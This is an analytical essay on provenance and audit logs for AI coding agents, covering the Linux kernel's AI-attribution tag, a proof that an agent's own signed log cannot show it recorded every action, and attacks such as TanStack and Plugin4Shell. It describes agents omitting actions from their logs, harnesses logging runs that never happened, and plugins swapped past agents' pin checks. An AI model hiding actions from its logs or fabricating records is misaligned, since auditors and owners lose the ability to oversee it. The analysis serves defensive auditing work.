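Cloud companies use a related technique to issue short-lived certificates to running programs, after checking properties of the requesting process. In *AI Identity*, a survey of identity systems for agents, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) write that such a certificate authenticates "the container and not the content". The party that receives the certificate knows it is communicating with a trusted process, but has no guarantee about what that process will do next. The same model can also give different outputs for the same input, so even perfect proof of an agent's identity would not show how it will behave.

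The model is harder to attest than the machine. A company that calls a model on a provider's servers normally trusts the provider about which model answered. Developers describe their models in published model cards, but Otsuka and colleagues note that nothing cryptographically ties a deployed model to its card.

In principle a provider could prove which model it ran. Let w be the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Let x be the prompt, r the random numbers that the provider uses to choose among likely words, and y the output. The provider publishes a digest of w in advance, and later proves that

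y = f(w, x, r)

where f is the model's computation. A zero-knowledge proof would let the provider do this without revealing w, though producing one takes far more computation than running the model.

Such a proof certifies that a computation took place as described. The model in the constructed example did write code that counts requests separately on each server, so a proof that it wrote this code would succeed. An operator could also run the model twenty times with different values of r and submit one output with a valid proof, and nobody would learn of the other nineteen. Hardware attestation also cannot show that a change is correct, because a sound harness running the expected model can produce a faulty one.

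### Markers in the commit

A trailer, a line of text at the end of a commit message, is a much lighter record. The Linux kernel project adopted one for AI assistance with version 7.0. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), the developer Sasha Levin promised to write the policy down but did not commit to enforcing it. Contributors who had used an AI tool were to add an "Assisted-by" trailer naming the agent and model version. The trailer has no signature of its own, and the project relied on contributors to declare their use of AI.

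By July 2026 kernel developers were arguing about whether the tag was worth having, in a mailing-list thread titled *Documentation: remove the requirement for LLM attribution*. In a reply, senior maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman (Greg KH, 2026) quotes Jeff Layton's complaint that not everyone followed the rule and that the signal-to-noise ratio was low. Kroah-Hartman defended the tag because he reviewed a patch differently if he knew that a language model had helped with it. He would have accepted a made-up model name, since he only wanted to know that a model had helped. David Hildenbrand found the tag of little use in daily work, because contributors might use a model without adding the tag, and the tag didn't show how they had used one.

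Later that month Corbet (2026) posted a patch by Christian Brauner, *coding-assistants: simplify attribution*, that would have shortened the tag to "Assisted-by: LLM". Brauner objected that model names gave software companies free advertising and gave reviewers little information. Corbet mentioned that at least one maintainer was deleting the tags before applying patches, so a commit could lack the tag even though its author had disclosed everything.

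In October Levin proposed dropping the requirement. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that, by his count, about 10% of the 18,533 commits in the run-up to Linux 7.3 had the tag, while developers believed that AI use was much wider. Some contributors had never heard of the rule, and others deliberately ignored it. Nobody knows the true share of commits that had AI help. If it were 50% (an invented figure) and every tag were accurate, four in nine untagged commits would have had AI help. Kroah-Hartman now supported removing the requirement.

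Posch (2026), in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*, wrote on 15 October as if the removal had already happened, but Linuxiac noted a day later that nobody had yet merged the patch. The kernel's rules had no section on attribution in November, so the removal has probably gone through. According to a passage from the news site LWN in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), maintainers still want to know how contributors made a patch, but would prefer to read it in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches. Reviewers would see the disclosure when they need it, but someone investigating a bug years later would not find it in the commit.

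Under the Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants*, only a human may add the "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies the right to submit the code, and that person still takes full responsibility for it. Under the same document, an AI assistant that finds a bug should try to reproduce it, verify that its fix works, and state plainly what it could not test.

Markers can also be false. Version 1.117 of Microsoft's editor VS Code began crediting Copilot, an AI coding assistant, by adding "Co-authored-by: Copilot" to commits by default. A bug made it credit Copilot with code completions from other sources, even for users who had switched the AI features off. Attested Delivery's *Recording AI Authorship in Provenance*, a guide for software teams, reports that Microsoft turned the default off in the next version and fixed the bug in the one after.

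Attested Delivery recommends a dedicated trailer, which the build service copies into its signed SLSA provenance. But the suggested script adds the trailer only if a setting on the programmer's computer names an agent. If the programmer hasn't filled in that setting, the provenance will list no AI assistance and still have a valid signature. The guide also puts the information in the build's external parameters and assumes that customers will ignore a field they don't recognise, but customers who follow SLSA's advice on unrecognised parameters would reject the file.

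Agent Trace, a draft format from January 2026, records the authorship of each line of code. Kainan and Hershman suggest combining it with their own design, which links sessions to a whole commit. Line records are fragile because they must stay matched to the code every time the commit history is rewritten. Git AI's *Improved Attribution and Harness Engineering* (2026), a notice from the maker of an attribution tool, lists operations that had caused the tool to lose authorship notes or assign them to the wrong author, including squash merges, which combine several commits into one, and pull requests from copies of a repository. Git AI has since fixed the cases it found and added tests for them.

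Git doesn't check author and committer names, so an attacker with a minor account can make a commit appear to come from a trusted maintainer. In October, GitHub announced in *Push attribution for commits in limited public preview* (2026) that it now also records which account uploaded each commit, and it authenticates that account itself. A new rule can block an upload if the committer's email address doesn't belong to the account, but it doesn't check the author field. The preview is open only to some enterprise customers.

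The pusher's identity is the hardest of these markers to fake because a party other than the author records it, but it identifies only an account.

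## What can be proved about signed logs

With both Kainan and Hershman's session logs and Figuera's receipts, an agent can do something that leaves no entry, and the existing entries will still verify. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove that no signature or hash chain on the agent's own log can close this gap, and they work out which other records are needed.

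### Claims that an auditor can settle

The paper starts from claims that companies make about their agents, such as "a person approves every external email". Nobody can check that sentence as it stands, because it gives no period, no definition of approval and no records. Zhao and colleagues call a claim auditable once it specifies four things: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the required records and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The auditor must also be able to obtain the records. "Our agent is safe" fails this definition before anyone opens a log. The definition adapts a step from ordinary auditing, in which the auditor asks, before accepting a job, whether suitable criteria exist and whether the evidence is obtainable. (The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow logging, but it doesn't name the records that would settle a particular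 claim.)

A claim that every action in scope followed a policy can get one of three verdicts. It is "contradicted" if the records establish that a single action broke the policy. It is "supported" if there is evidence that the records captured every action in scope, and each of those actions complied. In all other cases it is "undecidable", and the auditor names the missing record. If the violation is an absence, such as a missing approval, a "contradicted" verdict also requires the log that should contain the approval to be complete for the relevant period, because otherwise the approval may have existed and been lost from the log.

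### The email case

The paper's worked example is hypothetical, and no agent was run for it. A firm's agent reads documents in one folder, summarises them and emails them. Policy P-7, version 3, requires every email with an attachment to an outside address to fall within a grant, a signed permission that names the recipient and the attachment's digest. A signed-in person must have approved the grant before the agent sent the email. The claim is that every such email in March 2026 met P-7.

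Three parties write the records. The agent signs and hash-chains its own log. An authorization server logs the grants. A mail gateway, which every outgoing email must pass through, logs deliveries and computes each attachment's digest itself. The auditor considers five sets of evidence.

| Evidence | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's configuration, which includes an approval step and lets the agent email any domain | Claim undecidable | A configuration doesn't record what the agent sent |
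| Email tx-19: all three logs agree on recipient and digest, and the server logged a person's approval | This email met P-7 | Three separately written records match |
| Email tx-23: the agent's chat interface logged a confirmation and the gateway logged the delivery, but the server's complete log has no grant | Claim contradicted | A confirmation is not a grant |
| Email tx-31: the agent's entry names no grant, and the server has lost its log for that hour | This email undecidable | A grant may have existed |
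| A fourth email that appears in the gateway's log but not in the agent's log, which verifies | This email undecidable | Others may use the agent's account, so the sender is unknown |

For tx-19, the server logged the approval at 10:02:11 and the gateway logged the delivery at 10:02:15. These entries satisfy P-7, but they cannot show what the person understood about the attachment.

The confirmation for tx-23 is weak evidence because the agent's own software wrote it, and a bug or a dishonest operator could have produced it without anyone confirming anything. The verdict shows only that nobody approved a grant for the email, not that the user objected to it. The verdict also depends on when the hour missing from the server's log fell. P-7 lets a person approve a batch in advance, so if that hour had come before tx-23, it might have contained a grant for the email, and the auditor could not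 have contradicted the claim.

The fourth email matters most for signed session records. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), the predecessor of this paper, grades a log's protection on a scale from none through append-only and hash-chained to signed. The agent's log would get the top grade, yet it lists three emails and the gateway delivered four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the extra one outside its logged path, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the account. If the gateway had recorded which program sent each email, the auditor could have determined whether the agent sent the fourth. If it did, that email would also have contradicted the claim, as long as the server's log was complete.

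### Why a log that verifies can't support the claim

The proofs rest on assumptions about what each party can do. The audited party is the agent together with the team that runs it. It writes its own records and may sign them. It may omit actions from these records, but it never makes any up. The gateway is an example of an independent writer, a party that the audited party does not control. Such a writer accurately records whatever passes through it, and the audited party can't alter or forge those records. The proofs also assume that when an independent writer records an approval from a signed-in account, the account's holder gave it. A "world" is one possible history of the period, including all its records. A rule for reaching verdicts is sound if it never returns "supported" when the claim is false or "contradicted" when the claim is true.

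The central lemma concerns two worlds with the same records, where the claim is true in one and false in the other. Because the rule uses only the records, it must return the same verdict in both. "Supported" would be wrong in the world where the claim is false, and "contradicted" would be wrong where it is true, so a sound rule can return only "undecidable".

Contradicting the claim that every action in scope had a grant takes much less evidence than supporting it, because one exception is enough. Suppose the records show an action in scope, and the complete grant log has no grant for it. The action must have taken place, because independent writers are accurate and the audited party invents nothing. It can't have had a grant, because the audited party can't remove one from the server's log.

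Support is harder to establish, and three corollaries give conditions for it. Under the coverage corollary, if the agent could always have taken one more forbidden action without changing the independent records, no sound rule that reads those records ever returns "supported". The authorization corollary applies if the policy requires a person to approve each action together with the details that determine its effect, such as the recipient. If the independent records don't show such an approval for some action, they could have been the same even if nobody had given it, so again no sound rule returns "supported".

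The corollary on completeness applies the lemma to signed logs. Suppose the agent's log verifies and the claim is true. In a second world, everything is the same except that the agent also sends an email without a grant, by a route that no independent party records, and leaves it out of the log. The log has the same entries in both worlds, and so the same digests and signatures. Even if another company had stored the log's latest digest every minute, its copies would be the same, because the omitted email never entered any digest. Since the records are identical but the claim is true in one world and false in the other, by the lemma a sound rule has to return "undecidable". If the claim was false from the start, "supported" would have been wrong anyway. Signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints on the agent's own entries therefore can't justify "supported".

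The assumption that the audited party never invents an entry is generous, since a real harness could log a test run that never happened. Without this assumption, the verdict on tx-23 would be weaker, because only the agent's own entry shows that the agent sent that email, rather than someone else with access to the account. The corollaries would still hold, because allowing more possible worlds makes it harder for a rule to be sound.

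The conditions in the corollaries are necessary but not sufficient. For example, an auditor with a gateway log still needs to know that no email can bypass the gateway. Zhao and colleagues did not test their method, but they cite an experiment by Dai and colleagues in which a log kept outside the harness revealed omissions that a hash chain did not.

A sound rule must never be wrong. Auditors are less strict in practice, and they rely on sampling, which the paper leaves out. An owner could reasonably believe that a log is probably complete because the same harness has been reliable before. But the signature adds nothing to that belief, because the log would verify equally well with or without the omitted email.

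For coding agents, the hosting platform can provide an independent list of every merge into a protected branch. Local commands have no such second record by default, and Figuera's receipts don't cover them either. One remedy is to let the agent act only through a framework that logs its actions. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) proves that each action its framework approves or rejects adds exactly one entry to the log, for any program that satisfies the framework's typing rules. The theorem doesn't cover actions that bypass the framework.

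### Older versions of these distinctions

Financial auditors have long treated missing entries and false entries as separate problems. Under the international standard ISA 315, completeness means that the books contain every transaction they should, and occurrence means that the recorded transactions really happened. ACCA, an accountancy body, explains to its exam candidates that the tests for the two run in opposite directions. To test occurrence, an auditor picks entries from the sales ledger and looks for the matching invoices, dispatch notes and orders. To test completeness, the auditor starts from customers' orders and checks that each one reached the ledger. Verifying a signature starts from the log, so it can't find a missing entry such as the fourth email.

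The US audit regulator's standard on evidence, PCAOB's *AS 1105*, treats evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company as more reliable than evidence from inside it. An auditor who uses information the company produced has to test its accuracy and completeness, or test the company's controls over them. Under the standard, more evidence of the same type can't make up for poor quality. By the same reasoning, if an auditor doubts that a harness logs everything, more signed entries from that harness do little to resolve that doubt.

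Archivists distinguish between authenticity and reliability. Duranti's 1990s article *Reliability and Authenticity* calls a record authentic if it is the document it is presented as, and reliable if it can stand for the fact it is evidence of, as a certificate of citizenship can stand for the fact that someone is a citizen. Reliability depends on how complete the record's form is and how strictly rules governed its creation, so nobody can add it afterwards. Duranti argues that sealing or time-stamping an electronic message written without such rules does not make it reliable. By this standard, a SLSA level 3 build record is fairly reliable, because the platform creates it under controls that are hard to bypass. The agent's closing message, which gives a limit of 100 requests a minute for each account, is only authentic, even though its signature is just as valid.

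At around the same time, cryptographers were working out how far a log can be trusted on a machine that may fall into the wrong hands. Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, consider a machine that only occasionally contacts a trusted one. It authenticates entry j with a secret key Aⱼ, computes the next key as

Aⱼ₊₁ = H(Aⱼ)

and destroys the old one. Nobody can feasibly run the hash function H backwards, so an attacker who takes over after entry 50 gets A₅₁ but none of the earlier keys, and can't alter entries 1 to 50 without detection. The trusted machine knows the starting key, A₀, and can recompute all the others to check the log.

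This method doesn't protect anything written after the takeover, because the attacker then controls what the machine logs. It reveals deletion the next time the trusted machine checks the log, but can't prevent it. If an agent's owner distrusts the contractor who set up the harness, the owner must assume the takeover happened before the first entry, so none of the log is protected.

In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) do not assume that the party keeping the log starts out honest. Auditors repeatedly demand proofs that old entries are still there and unaltered, as outsiders now do with transparency logs. In a log of 80 million events, their prototype needed 3 KB to prove that a given event was present, whereas a hash chain might need 800 MB. But Crosby and Wallach acknowledge that the client submitting the events, which for a coding agent is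 the harness, "could insert garbage" if it is malicious.

Newer systems built for agents have the same limits. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) combine a hash chain with Merkle trees and publish the roots on a blockchain. In their tests on a synthetic log of 10,000 events, the full system detected every edit, deletion, reordering and fork. They did not test events that never reached the recorder, and they explicitly exclude completeness from the design's goals. They write that the recorder commits to the integrity of events and not to "state-transition correctness", which roughly means that each step led to the right result.

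### From a complete record to a correct change

Suppose the owner of the rate limiter gets all the records that Zhao and colleagues would ask for. The claim is that every agent commit merged into main in March had a passing test run and an approval before the merge. The hosting platform lists every merge, an independent test service lists every run, and the records all match. The claim is therefore "supported", but commit 41ab still lets an account make 300 requests a minute.

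The records would be the same whether the service ran on one server or three, but the limit works only with one server. By the lemma on identical records, any sound rule that uses only these records must therefore return "undecidable" for the claim "the limit works".

Two versions of the code, one right and one wrong, have different digests, so their records differ. But a verifier uses a digest only to check whether it equals another, and never compares the code with a specification. An honest record of the wrong code therefore passes every comparison of digests, identities and times, as an honest record of the right code does. Somebody could give the verifier a list of digests of correct programs, but they would first have to find out which programs were correct.

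Zhao and colleagues exclude questions of this kind from their method. A rule such as "discloses no identifying information" concerns meaning, so the fields in a log can't show whether an agent followed it. "Does what the owner asked" is the same kind of rule. A harness also can't observe support, as Wang and colleagues use the word. Either the agent asserts it, or a person or a model has to judge it afterwards.

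Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, separates four properties of a record of a decision. Conformance means that the record has the right fields and that they agree with one another. Adequacy means that its answers are specific enough to use, and fidelity means that what it states about the decision is true. The fourth property, merits, is whether the decision was right. Software can decide only conformance. Brandes made 164 defective variants of three invented records. Validation against the required format rejected all 51 that lacked a required section and none of the other 113. He wrote further checks that catch many of those 113, but a false record can pass them all. Because he designed both the defects and the checks, the counts illustrate a limit but don't estimate how often real records fail. For Brandes, a record can be good even if the decision was wrong, because an accurate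 record lets a reviewer find the error.

An approval does not by itself show that the work is correct. The US Center for Audit Quality (CAQ, 2019) tells auditors that a sign-off on a review is little or no evidence by itself that the review was effective.

A log can help check correctness if the checker has something to compare it with. *Janus* (2026) describes a system that lets an auditor recompute each recorded decision from the log. The idea comes from an older system called PeerReview, which replays a log against a reference implementation, a program that defines the correct behaviour. For the rate limiter, the reference implementation would be a working rate limiter.

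### Origin as evidence of quality

People who favour signed records reasonably reply that the origin of a change is also evidence of its quality. *PromptMark* (2026), a paper on watermarking code, calls the identity of the coder or maintainer "the anchor of trust". If one agent usually writes good code and another often doesn't, knowing which of them wrote a change helps a reviewer judge whether it is likely to be good.

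Suppose agents A and B each write half of a team's changes, and that 2% of A's changes and 20% of B's are faulty (all the numbers in this example are invented). If the team doesn't know which agent wrote a change, the chance that it is faulty is

0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 20% = 11%

A signed record that names A lowers this to 2%, and one that names B raises it to 20%. Now add a test suite that passes every correct change and catches 80% of the faulty ones. If p is the chance of a fault before the test, Bayes' rule gives the chance of a fault after a pass:

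0.2p / (0.2p + (1 − p))

For A, this is 0.004 / 0.984, or about 0.4%. For B, it is 0.04 / 0.84, or about 4.8%. A change by B that has passed the tests is more likely to be faulty than an untested change by A, so a reviewer who ignored origin would discard useful evidence.

The signature keeps the labels accurate. If one in ten changes labelled "A" came from B, the fault rate under that label would be 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%, nearly double A's true rate of 2%.

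However, the team has to get the 2% and 20% fault rates from checks of past changes, not from the signatures. Suppose A has 500 past changes with valid records, of which 10 were faulty. The team can count the 500 from the records but not the 10, because a faulty change gets the same kind of record as a correct one. If the team counted every merge with a valid record as a success, it would calculate a fault rate of zero for both agents.

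Any weakness in those checks carries over into the track record. If they find only half of the faults, a true fault rate of 4% looks like 2%. If every test starts only one server, A could get every multi-server change wrong and still have a perfect record. The record can also mislead if the team chooses which changes to check. Under AS 1105, auditors who pick items for a particular feature, such as looking suspicious, can't project the results to the whole population. A track record also applies only to one model, harness and mix of tasks, so a new model starts without one. If a team thoroughly checked 150 changes from a new model and found no faults, that would still be weak evidence of excellence, because a model with a 2% fault rate would produce 150 faultless changes in a row about one time in twenty.

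Under the auditing standard AS 1105, an auditor should consider the skill, reputation and standing of any specialist the company relies on, such as a property valuer. A highly skilled specialist's work needs less checking, but the auditor must still evaluate the data, assumptions and methods behind it.

Signatures might also improve work by deterring carelessness in the engineer named as an agent's accountable owner. Unlike the agent, the engineer has a career to protect, and may read the code more closely. This only works if somebody later finds the fault and uses the record to trace it to the engineer. People may also respond by improving the record instead of the work. Brandes cites a survey of 100 practitioners by Chappidi and colleagues. Most of those who had seen record-keeping change their organisation thought the change was positive, but some described colleagues who adjusted the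 timing or content of records or falsified them.

Recall, the ability to find an agent's other changes once one proves wrong, is probably the clearest practical benefit of signed logs. It shortens the time faulty code stays in use, but it can start only after somebody finds the first fault.

Knowing where a change came from can also help reviewers decide what to check. *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance* (2026) argues that a team that knows a change is machine-generated can run the checks that such code most often fails. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a laboratory study by Tang and colleagues of 28 developers working on short pieces of code. When told that a model had generated the code, the developers searched and verified more and made better repairs, though their mental workload also rose. The label helped because it led them to check more, so a valid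 signature on a pull request could make reviews worse if reviewers take it as a reason to check less.

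## Attacks in which the signatures or provenance were valid

Since 2020, attackers have several times delivered malicious software with a valid signature to customers. Such software is an extreme kind of incorrect work. For example, a customer who wanted a library for building web pages gets one that also steals passwords. The attacker also tries to hide the fault, which nobody did with the mistake in the rate limiter.

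### SolarWinds and xz

SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that large organisations use to monitor their networks. Intruders got into the servers that compiled Orion and installed a small program. When a build began, this program replaced one source file with a version containing a backdoor, hidden code that lets an outsider in, and afterwards it restored the original. SolarWinds signed the compiled files as usual and shipped them as updates from March 2020. SolarWinds estimated that up to 18,000 customers installed one of these updates.

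The signature correctly showed that the file came from SolarWinds and that nobody had changed it since it was signed. Reading the source code would not have revealed the backdoor, because it was never in the repository. The security company FireEye found the backdoor in December 2020 while investigating a theft of its own tools, after noticing that somebody had registered a second phone to an employee's account.

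xz is a compression tool that almost every Linux system includes. For about two years, somebody using the name Jia Tan sent its maintainer useful patches and, without breaking into any system, eventually gained the right to publish releases. In February and March 2024, Jia Tan published and signed two versions containing a backdoor. The signatures were valid because an authorised maintainer had made the releases with the right key.

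Jia Tan hid most of the malicious code in the repository, inside compressed test files that no reviewer could read. The script that activated it was only in the release archive, which Jia Tan had prepared and uploaded. If Linux distributions had accepted only archives that a hosted service had built from the repository, Jia Tan would have had to commit the script too, and somebody might have noticed it there. But a maintainer could have committed it, and the backdoored release would then have had accurate provenance. SLSA's *Threats & mitigations* leaves customers to find other grounds for trusting a producer who might be malicious, such as the producer's reputation, but Jia Tan had spent two years building a reputation.

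Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, exposed the backdoor at the end of March. He had noticed that remote logins to a test machine took about half a second longer than they should, and traced the delay to xz.

The two cases need different remedies. Orion's compiled files did not match its source, so anyone who rebuilt it on a clean machine would have got different files. But when the maintainer is malicious, an uncompromised build service can correctly compile the backdoor.

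### The TanStack compromise

TanStack is a family of open-source JavaScript libraries for web applications. On 11 May 2026, between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages, two of each. TanStack's Tanner Linsley wrote an account of the attack the same day, and traeai's *Postmortem* reproduces it.

The day before, the attacker had copied TanStack's main repository and added a malicious commit to the copy. The commit's author name was "claude", with an invented GitHub address, and Linsley notes that it had nothing to do with Anthropic's model. On the morning of 11 May the attacker opened a pull request from the copy. One of TanStack's automated checks, which measures package size, ran the proposed code, which left altered files in a cache of downloaded files that the release build also used. The attacker then made the pull request identical to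 the main branch, so that it listed no changed files, and closed it. This took 42 minutes, and nobody at TanStack had approved or merged anything.

Nearly eight hours later, a maintainer merged an unrelated fix, which started the release workflow. The workflow restored the altered files from the cache, and the malicious code in them ran on the build machine. It took the workflow's identity token from the machine's memory and used it to publish packages straight to npm. A second merge started another run, which published the second set. The attacker never modified the release workflow, according to OSV's advisory *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), so a customer who inspected release.yml would have found nothing wrong.

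The packages collected credentials for cloud services, GitHub and npm from any machine that installed them. They then republished the victim's own packages with the same code added, which made the attack a worm. *TeamPCP's Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back* (Kurmi, 2026) names the worm Mini Shai-Hulud and attributes it to a group called TeamPCP. SLSA counted more than 170 affected packages, including some from Mistral AI and UiPath. Google Cloud describes attacks by the same group on npm, PyPI and Docker Hub from February to May. One victim, the monitoring company Grafana Labs, concluded in its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) that the intrusion had stayed within its GitHub environment and had not reached customers' production systems.

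Kurmi, of StepSecurity, which was officially credited with the discovery, reproduces the provenance of one malicious package. It lists the repository TanStack/router, the branch main, the workflow release.yml, GitHub's hosted machines as the builder, and the address of the run. All of these fields were true. SLSA calls the attestations indistinguishable from those on genuine packages, and a customer who compared each field with its expected value would have accepted them. But malicious code had made the package while release.yml was running, whereas a reader of the provenance would naturally infer that release.yml had built it from TanStack's source code.

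### The failed runs

Both runs that published malicious packages ended in failure. The malicious code broke TanStack's tests, and release.yml publishes only if the tests pass, so the workflow skipped its publishing step. The tests had detected a problem, but the attacker was able to publish without that step.

GitHub marked the first run as failed eight seconds after its packages reached npm, and the second run six seconds after its packages did. SLSA points out that an alert for packages published during a failed run would have revealed the attack within minutes. The provenance included the run's address, so a customer's software could have looked up the result, but the standard tools do not look it up.

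SLSA also suggests that such an alert could have shortened the exposure by hours. That seems like an overestimate, because an outside researcher reported the malicious packages to TanStack at about 19:50, half an hour after the first ones appeared (the postmortem elsewhere gives 20 minutes). Much of the remaining exposure came from slow removal. npm does not let maintainers withdraw a package that other packages depend on, so TanStack had to ask npm's staff to do it.

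The clue also depended on the attacker breaking the tests by mistake. If the tests had kept passing, both runs would have ended in success. Linsley's postmortem lists the broken tests as good luck, because otherwise the attacker could have gone on publishing unnoticed for hours longer.

The contents of the packages exposed the attack. Kurmi compared one package with its clean predecessor and found that the number of files had risen from 101 to 124 and the unpacked size had more than tripled. The package included a new 2.3 MB file that was not on its own list of what it should contain. According to Appwrite, Socket, another security company, says its scanner flagged every malicious version within six minutes. TanStack had no alerts on its own releases.

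### Whether the attestations were Level 3

Kurmi's report and several others described the packages as carrying valid SLSA Build Level 3 attestations, the first known from an npm worm. SLSA replied that the signatures were valid but that npm's provenance reaches only Level 2. The attestation printed in Kurmi's report names no level, so it cannot show which level is correct.

SLSA has the better of this argument. It wrote the definition, and the attack relied on three things that level 3 forbids.

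| Part of the attack | Would level 3 have stopped it? |
|---|---|
| A stranger's pull request runs with the repository's privileges | No, SLSA does not assess which events may start a workflow |
| That run alters a cache that the release build reads | Yes, no build may put false entries in another build's cache |
| The altered files change what the release build does | Yes, no build may influence the environment of a later one |
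| Code inside the build takes the identity used for signing | Yes, build steps may not reach the platform's secrets |

SLSA has an interest in this answer because it protects the reputation of level 3, but SLSA also explains what level 3 would not have prevented. If the attacker had got the same code into the release build through an approved commit or a malicious library, a level 3 platform could have isolated the build, guarded its key and signed an accurate record of a malicious package. SLSA says that once an attacker's code runs inside a trusted workflow, no policy on the attestation can repair the damage. Kurmi likewise writes that provenance identifies the pipeline that made a package but doesn't confirm that the pipeline behaved as intended.

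Customers could have refused anything below level 3, but they would then also have refused TanStack's genuine releases, which came from the same builder with the same kind of record.

TanStack has since removed the trigger that ran strangers' code, switched off its caches and pinned its third-party build tools to exact commits, according to heise online's *After cyberattacks*. *A Retrospective Survey of 2024/2025 Open Source Supply Chain Compromises* links the trigger to several severe earlier compromises and advises projects never to use it. These changes make the build safer, but a customer who reads only the provenance can't tell whether a release was made before or after them.

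In another series of npm attacks, the branch did differ from the usual one. Arrange Act Assert's *The trusted publishing setting that would have blocked the npm snapshot-branch attacks* explains that the attackers could push branches to the projects' repositories, and that they created a workflow on a side branch with the same filename as the real release workflow. npm checked the repository and the filename, which both matched, and displayed valid provenance for the malicious versions. The build's identity token also named the branch, but npm did not check it by default. npm's provenance can record the branch, as it did for TanStack, so a customer who accepted only releases built from main could probably have rejected these versions.

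Adventures in Nodeland, a newsletter on JavaScript development, criticises developers for treating provenance as a strong defence against such attacks, which it isn't. The side-branch attacks worked partly because nobody had compared all the fields, but doing so would have made no difference in the TanStack attack.

### Plugin4Shell

In September 2026, three researchers found a different kind of flaw, this one in the coding agents. Users can extend these agents with plugins, which run with the same access to files and systems as the agent. A marketplace lists each plugin with the digest of a reviewed commit. This is called pinning, and it is supposed to ensure that the agent installs that commit even if the plugin's owner later changes the code.

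AIR Security, which discovered the flaw, reports in *Plugin4Shell* that four major agents (Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI) requested the pinned commit but never confirmed that they had received it. Someone in control of a plugin's repository could make the request return different code, which the agent would install as if it were the reviewed version. The attacker could be the plugin's owner, the case Constantin (2026) describes in *Plugin4Shell*, or someone who had taken over the repository. AIR says its earlier research covered 925 add-ons, in use on 134,000 agents, that outsiders could hijack by taking over their repositories.

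The record here was false because the agent's settings named commit X while the machine ran commit Y, whereas TanStack's provenance accurately described a build that had gone wrong. Cryptography could have caught the mismatch, because the agent only had to compare the identifier of the commit it received with the pin. If a harness had copied the pin into a signed session log, the log would have contained the same error.

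AIR calls the attack "zero-click" because the victim needs to do nothing after installing a plugin. *Plugin4Shell* (Sakis, 2026), a German blog post, adds that automatic updates must be on. Sakis also reports that by 21 September, Anthropic and OpenAI had fixed their agents, GitHub had not, and Gemini CLI would receive no fix because Google had discontinued it. AIR argues that marketplaces can't fully close the gap because the agent, not the marketplace, fetches the code. AIR is probably right, although it sells a competing marketplace and says its own customers were safe.

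AIR's researchers found the flaw by studying how the agents fetch plugins. Their disclosure describes what an attacker could do, so it is weaker evidence of harm than TanStack's postmortem.

### axios, where the provenance was missing

Missing provenance can be informative too. *Supply Chain Attack on Axios Pulls Malicious Dependency from npm* (Willison, 2026) describes an attack on axios, a JavaScript library for sending web requests, which has 101 million downloads a week. On 31 March 2026, an attacker published versions 1.14.1 and 0.30.4 with a new dependency that stole credentials and let the attacker control the victim's computer. The attacker had apparently used a leaked long-lived npm token.

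npm keeps a public record of who published each version. For version 1.14.0, as Datadog Security Labs found, the record named GitHub Actions, GitHub's build service, through trusted publishing. For the malicious 1.14.1 it named a user who had logged in directly. The malicious versions also had no provenance, according to VentureBeat. All of this was accurate. The attacker had a token that could publish to npm but could not make axios's own workflow attest to the package, so the malicious release looked different from the one before it.

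Willison writes that axios had not yet adopted trusted publishing, which conflicts with Datadog's reading of the record for 1.14.0. VentureBeat suggests that the project had set up trusted publishing but left an old token active, which npm still accepted, so both could be partly right.

Datadog used the change of publisher as one of two signs that somebody had taken over a maintainer's account. The change helped explain the attack, but there is no good evidence that it led to the first detection. According to VentureBeat, the first infections came 89 seconds after the axios release was published, and Socket's scanner flagged the release within six minutes. Version 1.14.1 stayed available for about three hours, according to Datadog Security Labs, and anyone who installed axios in that time without specifying a version received it.

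An automatic rule could have blocked the release sooner. npm had no such rule, but pnpm, a program that installs npm packages, has a setting that refuses a release with weaker evidence of origin than earlier ones, as pnpm's *Mitigating supply chain attacks* explains. A newsroom's account of its security measures, which pnpm (2025) published a few months before the axios attack, ranks that evidence in three levels: trusted publishing, then provenance alone, then nothing. Version 1.14.1 of axios fell from the top level to the bottom, so the setting should have blocked it before anyone had examined its code.

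The same rule would have let the malicious TanStack packages through, because their evidence was as strong as that of earlier releases. By default, pnpm now waits one day before installing new versions. This delay doesn't depend on provenance and would probably have kept out both, but it works only if somebody else finds the malicious code within that day.

Refusing releases that have lost their provenance also blocks some legitimate ones. According to daily.dev's summary, StepSecurity flagged a version of the package @kilocode/cli that had lost its provenance because of a move to a new repository. aube's *Trust policy downgrades* lists other innocent causes, such as a maintainer publishing a fix by hand. Blocking a legitimate release does fairly little harm if the previous version still works, but it does more if the blocked release fixes a security flaw.

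### Attacks that never become cases

We can't work out from these reports how often provenance prevents an attack, because the attacks it stops may go unreported. Suppose that 100 attackers a year try to publish malicious packages (the numbers here are invented). Provenance checks stop 90 of them, and the other ten hijack a build and publish with valid attestations. If the 90 failures go unreported, the public record contains only ten attacks, all with valid provenance. The record would be the same if only ten attackers had tried, all ten had hijacked a build, and the checks had stopped nobody.

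Provenance checks have probably prevented some attacks. According to SLSA, level 2 protects against dependency confusion, in which an attacker registers an impostor package and hopes that a company's software will fetch it. The attacker can't produce provenance that names the genuine repository, so a customer who checks the repository will reject the package. That reasoning is sound, but SLSA doesn't report how many impostors have been rejected, and an attacker who expects the check may not try. Package managers could count the releases they refuse, but someone would still have to find out which were malicious.

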